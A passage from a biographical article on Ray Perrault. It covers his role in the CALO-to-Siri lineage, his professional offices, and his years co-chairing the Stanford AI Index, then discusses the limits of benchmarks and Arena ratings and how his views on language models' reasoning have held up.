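Cheyer traced the idea to a prototype he built with colleagues in 1993, a decade before DARPA's award. In an interview for Pioneers of AI's *Hey Siri, who made you?*, he recalled wanting an assistant that would find services on computers around the world and combine them to carry out a request. He worked on the idea on the side for 15 years. Meanwhile, Winarsky and Mark started an SRI study called Vanguard, separate from CALO, to find out why people were not using data services on their phones. Vanguard also produced a prototype assistant, less capable than CALO but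 more practical. Mark said Siri's basic concept came from combining CALO's office assistant with the need identified in the Vanguard study.

Both software and ideas passed from CALO to Siri. The new company gave SRI a stake in exchange for a licence to key CALO software, and CALO engineers adapted their learning technology for phones. But Winarsky told Xconomy that the licence covered only a small part of CALO's intellectual property. Learning also seems to have been less central to the first Siri app than to CALO. HuffPost described the 2010 version as only "on the verge" of working out its users' preferences.

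SRI's *Siri* credits both CALO and joint work with EPFL, a Swiss technical university, for some of Siri's technology. Cheyer and his doctoral student Didier Guzzoni developed Active Ontologies, a framework for building AI components and making them work together. According to *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022), Guzzoni's design was meant to unify the services in PAL, mainly those of CALO, and first led to a consumer version of CALO at SRI.

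Siri also interpreted language differently from the parsers Perrault had studied for his thesis. Given "I want to see a thriller", it recognised "thriller" as a type of film and looked for something it could do with films, rather than starting with the sentence's grammar. Speech recognition came from outside companies and was added late. Xconomy reported that the team had originally expected to launch a text-only product. Information about restaurants, films and tickets came from more than 40 outside web services.

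SRI spun off the company in 2007, and its founders were Dag Kittlaus, Cheyer and Tom Gruber. HuffPost named the people who planned Siri at a retreat, and Perrault was not among them. He helped lead the project that supplied some of Siri's ideas and software and directed the laboratory that ran the project, but these accounts do not credit him with designing Siri.

Apple bought the company in April 2010, less than three months after the app came out. Xconomy's interviewer asked Winarsky whether $150 million was a lot for taxpayers to spend on technology that now belonged to Apple. He replied that most of CALO's technology was not part of the deal, and that income from consumers would pay for further development that the government would otherwise have had to fund. The first point is the more direct answer, because SRI could still license the rest of CALO to others.

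### Offices, editorships and awards

Perrault began serving in professional societies before he left Toronto. He was secretary of Canada's national AI society from 1980 to 1982, according to CAIAC's *Past Executive Committees*. In 1983 he was president of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language and computers. The ACL list of presidents also includes Joyce Friedman, his doctoral advisor, and William Woods, who invented the ATN.

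ACL presidents serve for one year. Under the society's current rules, they join the executive committee two years before their term and afterwards serve on the committee that nominates new officers. Perrault served on the nominating committee from 1984 to 1986. He also organised a panel at the society's 1983 meeting on the computational complexity of grammars, the subject of his 1984 survey.

His longest service was to the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which runs one of the field's main research conferences, then held every two years. IJCAI's *Former Trustees serving on the Executive Committee* lists him as a trustee from 1991 to 2001 and president of the board from 1993 to 1997, while the later presidents on the list each served two years. He was also conference chair in 1995.

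From 2001 to 2010, Perrault was co-editor-in-chief of *Artificial Intelligence*, a leading journal in the field. Its editors-in-chief oversee how it finds, reviews and selects papers, and Elsevier publishes it. The editorial work became part of IJCAI in 2002, according to the journal's *Organization and Governance*. Perrault shared the position with Erik Sandewall, who dates their joint editorship to 2002–2006 in Linköping University's *Erik Sandewall Past Organizational Activities*.

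Perrault later chaired the board of trustees of the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), an independent nonprofit research institute in Berkeley. Stanford HAI's biography gives no date for his appointment, but it came after May 2014, when *International Computer Science Institute Appoints Former Drexel Senior Vice Provost Deborah Crawford* (ICSI, 2014) identified Prabhakar Raghavan as chair.

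The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, now the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) made Perrault a founding fellow in 1990. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) elected him a fellow in 2018. In 2011, IJCAI gave him its Donald E. Walker Distinguished Service Award. Walker had built up SRI's natural language group in the 1970s, and he was secretary-treasurer of the ACL during Perrault's year as president.

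## Measuring AI progress: the AI Index and Perrault's public views

In 2017, the year he stepped down as director of the AIC, Perrault joined the steering committee of the AI Index, whose annual reports cover AI research, performance, economics, policy and public opinion. Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, conceived the Index and chose the committee. The One Hundred Year Study on AI, a Stanford project, helped fund the Index because the study's leaders wanted regular figures to supplement their occasional reviews of the field.

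Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017) compared the Index to gross domestic product (GDP), which measures what an economy has produced. A forecast estimates what it will produce, and an advocate may use either number to argue for a tax cut. Shoham wanted a "fact-based measuring stick" for AI, and the Index's leaders still leave policy conclusions to readers. However, measurements are not always easy to distinguish from forecasts. The first "top takeaway" in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is that AI capability is accelerating and "not plateauing", which readers could easily take as a prediction.

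### How the Index works

The steering committee leads the project, and a small staff at Stanford HAI produces the report. For the 2026 edition, the staff were editor-in-chief Sha Sajadieh and research manager Loredana Fattorini, with help from three affiliated researchers and two students. Perrault is listed as a contributor to every chapter, but the lists do not separate people who supplied data from people who gave advice.

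Much of the data comes from outside organisations, including Epoch AI, GitHub, LinkedIn and McKinsey. Scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) come from public leaderboards and from companies' own papers, blog posts and product announcements.

The first report, Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), sorted its indicators into two main groups. "How much" indicators covered the volume of activity, such as conference attendance and venture capital. "How good" indicators covered technical performance, such as how well computers could understand images or prove theorems. The report also combined academic and industry trends into one number, an experimental "vibrancy index".

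The committee later became more cautious about single numbers. For the 2019 edition, it offered an online tool for comparing countries on 34 indicators. It let users set the parameters because it considered a single ranking too tricky. In 2020, the Index's staff asked more than 140 readers what to improve. Readers wanted more on technical performance, on diversity and ethics, and on differences between countries. The staff expanded all three, but found that good data on diversity and ethics often did not exist.

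Perrault has cited the report's length as a sign of AI's growing importance. He gave SRI the page counts for 2017 and 2024 in the table below. The 2019 figure is from infoDOCKET's *Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Releases AI Index 2019 Report* (2019), and the 2026 figure is from an SRI article (2026).

| Edition | Length | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 60 pages | At least 18 measures, with a strong US bias that Shoham acknowledged |
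| 2019 | 291 pages | Three times as many data sets as in 2018 |
| 2024 | About 500 pages | New material on measuring fairness, privacy and security |
| 2026 | 423 pages | First separate chapters on science and on medicine |

### Perrault's time on the committee

According to the same SRI article, Perrault has co-chaired the committee since 2017. He was a member from the start, but the early reports show that he became co-chair later. Shoham was the only chair in *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report*, by Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2018). Shoham was still chair in *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report*, by Perrault, Shoham and colleagues (2019), which lists Perrault as report coordinator and first author. The co-directors of the next edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (March 2021), were Perrault and Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI when the Index began and later co-founded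 Anthropic.

Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index* lists Clark as co-chair from 2019 to 2024. If that is right, the handover came at the end of 2019, because VentureBeat's *AI Index 2019 assesses global AI research investment and impact* (2019) still identified Shoham as chair that December. Perrault became co-chair between December 2019 and March 2021. He presented the 2023 report in that role, and in January 2026 Stanford HAI (2026) named him and Yolanda Gil, of the University of Southern California, as co-chairs. They signed the opening message of the April 2026 report.

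By November 2026, Stanford HAI's people page listed Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce Research, and Gil as co-chairs and no longer included Perrault. It also labelled Savarese "Chair-Elect". An older listing, Stanford HAI's *AI Index*, gave Gil that label when Perrault was co-chair. This would fit a planned rotation, but Stanford HAI has not given a reason for the change.

### An example: Arena ratings

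One of the technical indicators in the 2026 report comes from Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes. A user enters a prompt, reads the answers of two models without knowing which is which, and votes for the better one. Arena converts thousands of votes into ratings using the Elo system, which comes from chess. On the standard Elo scale, a model rated d points above another should win about 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the comparisons between them.

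In early 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI had ratings of 1,503, 1,495, 1,494 and 1,481. The gap between first and fourth was 22 points. It had been 97 points in 2023, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. By the formula, a 97-point lead means winning about 64 percent of comparisons and a 22-point lead about 53 percent, so voters in 2026 had almost no preference between the leading companies' models.

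The ratings only compare models with one another, so they do not show how capable the models are. If every model improved by the same amount, the gaps would stay the same. Voters may also prefer a wrong answer to a right one, and the 2026 report cites research by Singh and colleagues on biases towards longer answers, certain styles and whichever answer comes first. Developers have a further advantage if they can try out several versions of a model before one appears on the public leaderboard. The narrowing gap could mean that the models have become equally good or that every company has learned what Arena's voters like.

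### The 2020 paper on measurement

The Index's leaders had discussed problems of this kind in October 2019, at a Stanford workshop with more than 150 experts. In *Measurement in AI Policy*, Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020) summarised more than 40 presentations and drew six questions from them: how to define AI, what counts as technical progress, how to use data on publications, and how to measure AI's economic effects, its social effects and the risks of systems already in use. Many of the paper's detailed arguments come from the workshop's speakers. Perrault explained several points himself in an interview for Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020).

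Totals for AI investment depend on how it is defined. Perrault gave the example of self-driving cars, which depend on AI even though it is a fairly small share of the cost of building them. A country's investment in AI will look much larger if analysts count all the money spent on these cars. He pointed out that people who want more government funding have a reason to choose figures that show underinvestment, while others may prefer figures that make spending look high.

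Technical progress is hard to measure for a different reason. Researchers usually compare algorithms by their scores on a public data set. An algorithm can improve on that data set without improving much at the task the data set is meant to represent, a problem called overfitting. Once a data set becomes too easy, researchers move to a harder one. This keeps the competition useful but interrupts the series of scores, so nobody can track AI performance over decades the way economists track GDP.

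Claims of "human-level" performance have a similar weakness. Christopher Potts of Stanford, one of the speakers, noted that they always refer to a score on a narrow benchmark, although people often mistake them for claims about a general ability such as answering questions. He gave the example of asking a system to complete "Father Chrostmas is also known as". A person ignores the misspelling and answers "Santa Claus", but language systems of the time could easily fail. Potts recommended tests that are easy for people and hard for machines, and tests of whether a system declines to answer when it should.

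Perrault added that accuracy should not be the only measure, because a system that gets the same result with less data and computing power is also an advance. He also said that people could ask their phones far more questions than they could once look up, but that it was unclear whether this made them more productive.

The paper by Mishra and colleagues is valuable for its diagnosis of the six problems, and much of what it described became more serious as models improved. It does not rank the problems by importance or propose a single better measure.

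### Doubts about benchmarks in 2026

The 2026 report discusses at length what benchmarks can no longer show. The simplest problem is saturation, when the best scores are so close to the maximum that a test cannot separate the models. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge designed to be harder than its predecessor, the top 15 models were all within about four percentage points of each other. Another problem is contamination, when test questions end up in a model's training data and its score may partly reflect memory.

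Some benchmarks also contain invalid questions. The report gives rates for nine of them, from 2 percent for the mathematics part of MMLU to 42 percent for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. If it means that here, the proportion of invalid questions in GSM8K as a whole is probably much lower.

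A benchmark can also measure a different ability from the one it is named for. Models can now accept very long texts, but a high score on a long-text test may come from information learned in training rather than from the text. When researchers separated these two sources, a model that had ranked seventh moved to first. Stanford HAI also reported that independent testers sometimes found lower performance than developers had claimed, and that the most capable models were among the least transparent.

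Despite this, the Index assumes that the results companies report are accurate. The report states this assumption openly, and it is practical, since the staff could not rerun every test for every model. But it means readers should treat many of the scores as companies' claims, especially where no independent result exists.

### Criticism and independence

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, draws on the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that people who know how they will be assessed start to work towards the measure instead of the goal behind it. Better benchmarks can reduce this problem but not remove it, so the article calls for oversight bodies that can detect when their own tests are failing. The argument is not specifically about the Index, but it applies to any publication that draws attention to benchmark scores. The Index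 partly addresses the problem by reviewing its own benchmarks.

An opinion article in SupplyChainBrain was more hostile to the 2017 report. Its author argued that current methods depend on brute computing force and do not deserve the name "intelligent", and associated a committee member, Erik Brynjolfsson, with the view that machines will soon displace many workers. The author disputed what AI is and what it will do, but did not identify an error in how the Index collected its data.

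The committee's links to industry raise a more direct concern. Five of the 18 people on the 2026 committee were affiliated with companies, including Clark at Anthropic and James Manyika at Google, and the report compares both companies' models with those of competitors. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Toutiao helped fund the first edition. The Index's sponsors in 2020 included Google, OpenAI and McKinsey, which also supplies it with data.

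The Index's leaders have addressed independence in general terms. Shoham told VentureBeat in 2019 that they set out to be "religious about the quality and objectivity of the data". The 2026 report's introduction notes that much AI data comes from organisations with a stake in the technology's success, and describes the Index as independent. Stanford HAI publishes the raw data, which lets outsiders check the charts but not the committee's decisions about which indicators to include or whose figures to trust. A conflict of interest would matter most in those decisions.

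### Perrault on language models

In the 2024 interview with SRI, Perrault discussed the weaknesses of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They "hallucinate", producing false or inconsistent statements. When he asked ChatGPT to summarise his career, it got two or three things clearly wrong. SRI's account also listed a lack of planning and symbolic reasoning, and Perrault gave chess as an example. The models had presumably been trained on a great many chess games, yet played far worse than simple programs on a phone.

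Perrault doubted that larger budgets would help. Google's Gemini Ultra had cost an estimated $191 million to train, and he said that more training with "the same fundamental algorithms" would not solve fundamental problems. SRI was instead pursuing small language models, which work with a limited body of expert material and follow rules set by human experts.

Perrault developed the point about reasoning in July 2025, Lee reported in *USC ISI and Stanford HAI Host 2025 AI Index Panel*. He said a poem only has to be amusing, but an approximate answer to a mathematical problem is not good enough. His test was multiplying two 20-digit numbers. A trained child with a pencil can do it by applying the same rules repeatedly, but language models made more mistakes as the numbers grew. Newer "reasoning" models failed in the same way, but at slightly larger numbers. One remedy was to have the model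 pass such problems to a conventional program and use the result. Perrault agreed with those who thought AI ultimately needed a single architecture that could do everything, and told the audience to "forget about AGI" (artificial general intelligence) until someone had built one.

Results from 2026 count strongly against the idea that AI models cannot reason. In May, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November, AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, described the Riemann proof as one of the events that had spooked many in the AI industry.

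These proofs do not show whether a model can multiply 20-digit numbers without error, so Perrault's narrower point about applying rules reliably could still hold. But he had also concluded from such failures that the systems could not reason and were therefore "not even close" to AGI, and that inference no longer holds.

The evidence on planning is mixed. In *Inside the AI Index*, Lynch (2026) reported that AI agents' success rate on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, had risen from 20 percent in 2025 to 77.3 percent. Such tasks usually take several steps, so the gain suggests that planning had improved considerably since 2024. Lynch still listed multiple-step planning among AI's weaker areas. The chess comparison is less informative because it sets a general system against a program built for one game, and a model could lose at chess but still find a new proof.

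Perrault's concern about reliability has held up better. Stanford HAI reported in April 2026 that Gemini Deep Think had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model at reading analogue clocks was right only 50.1 percent of the time. On OSWorld, which tests AI agents on tasks in real operating systems, their success rate had risen from 12 percent to about 66 percent, but they still failed roughly one attempt in three. These figures do not measure hallucination directly, but it had not disappeared either. In November 2026 Stanford researchers used documented cases of hallucination to build a benchmark for tracking AI use in four US state courts.

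His claim about training costs is harder to test because it applies only to training with unchanged algorithms. Developers spent more, but they also taught models to work through problems step by step, and such models tend to rank higher on MMLU-Pro. The advances since 2024 would refute Perrault only if spending alone had produced them. He could still be right if step-by-step reasoning counts as a new method, but not if it counts as a modest extension of the old ones.

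### Regulation and the pace of change

Perrault also said in 2024 that policymakers need ways to measure whether AI systems are fair, secure and able to keep data private before they can decide how to regulate them. The 2026 report supports this view. It found that almost all leading developers published results on capability benchmarks, but few did so consistently for safety and fairness. Average scores on an index of how much developers disclose about their models fell from 58 to 40 in a year. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the chapter on these subjects, describes its discussion as limited by "persistent gaps in measurement".

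Even with better measures, regulators would have to make trade-offs. Research cited in the 2026 report found that improving one quality, such as safety, can worsen another, such as accuracy.

When the 2026 report came out in April, Perrault told SRI that he was "both surprised and not surprised" by the state of AI. He said researchers had long recognised that AI could change the world, but the pace of the past several years "isn't something we could have anticipated".
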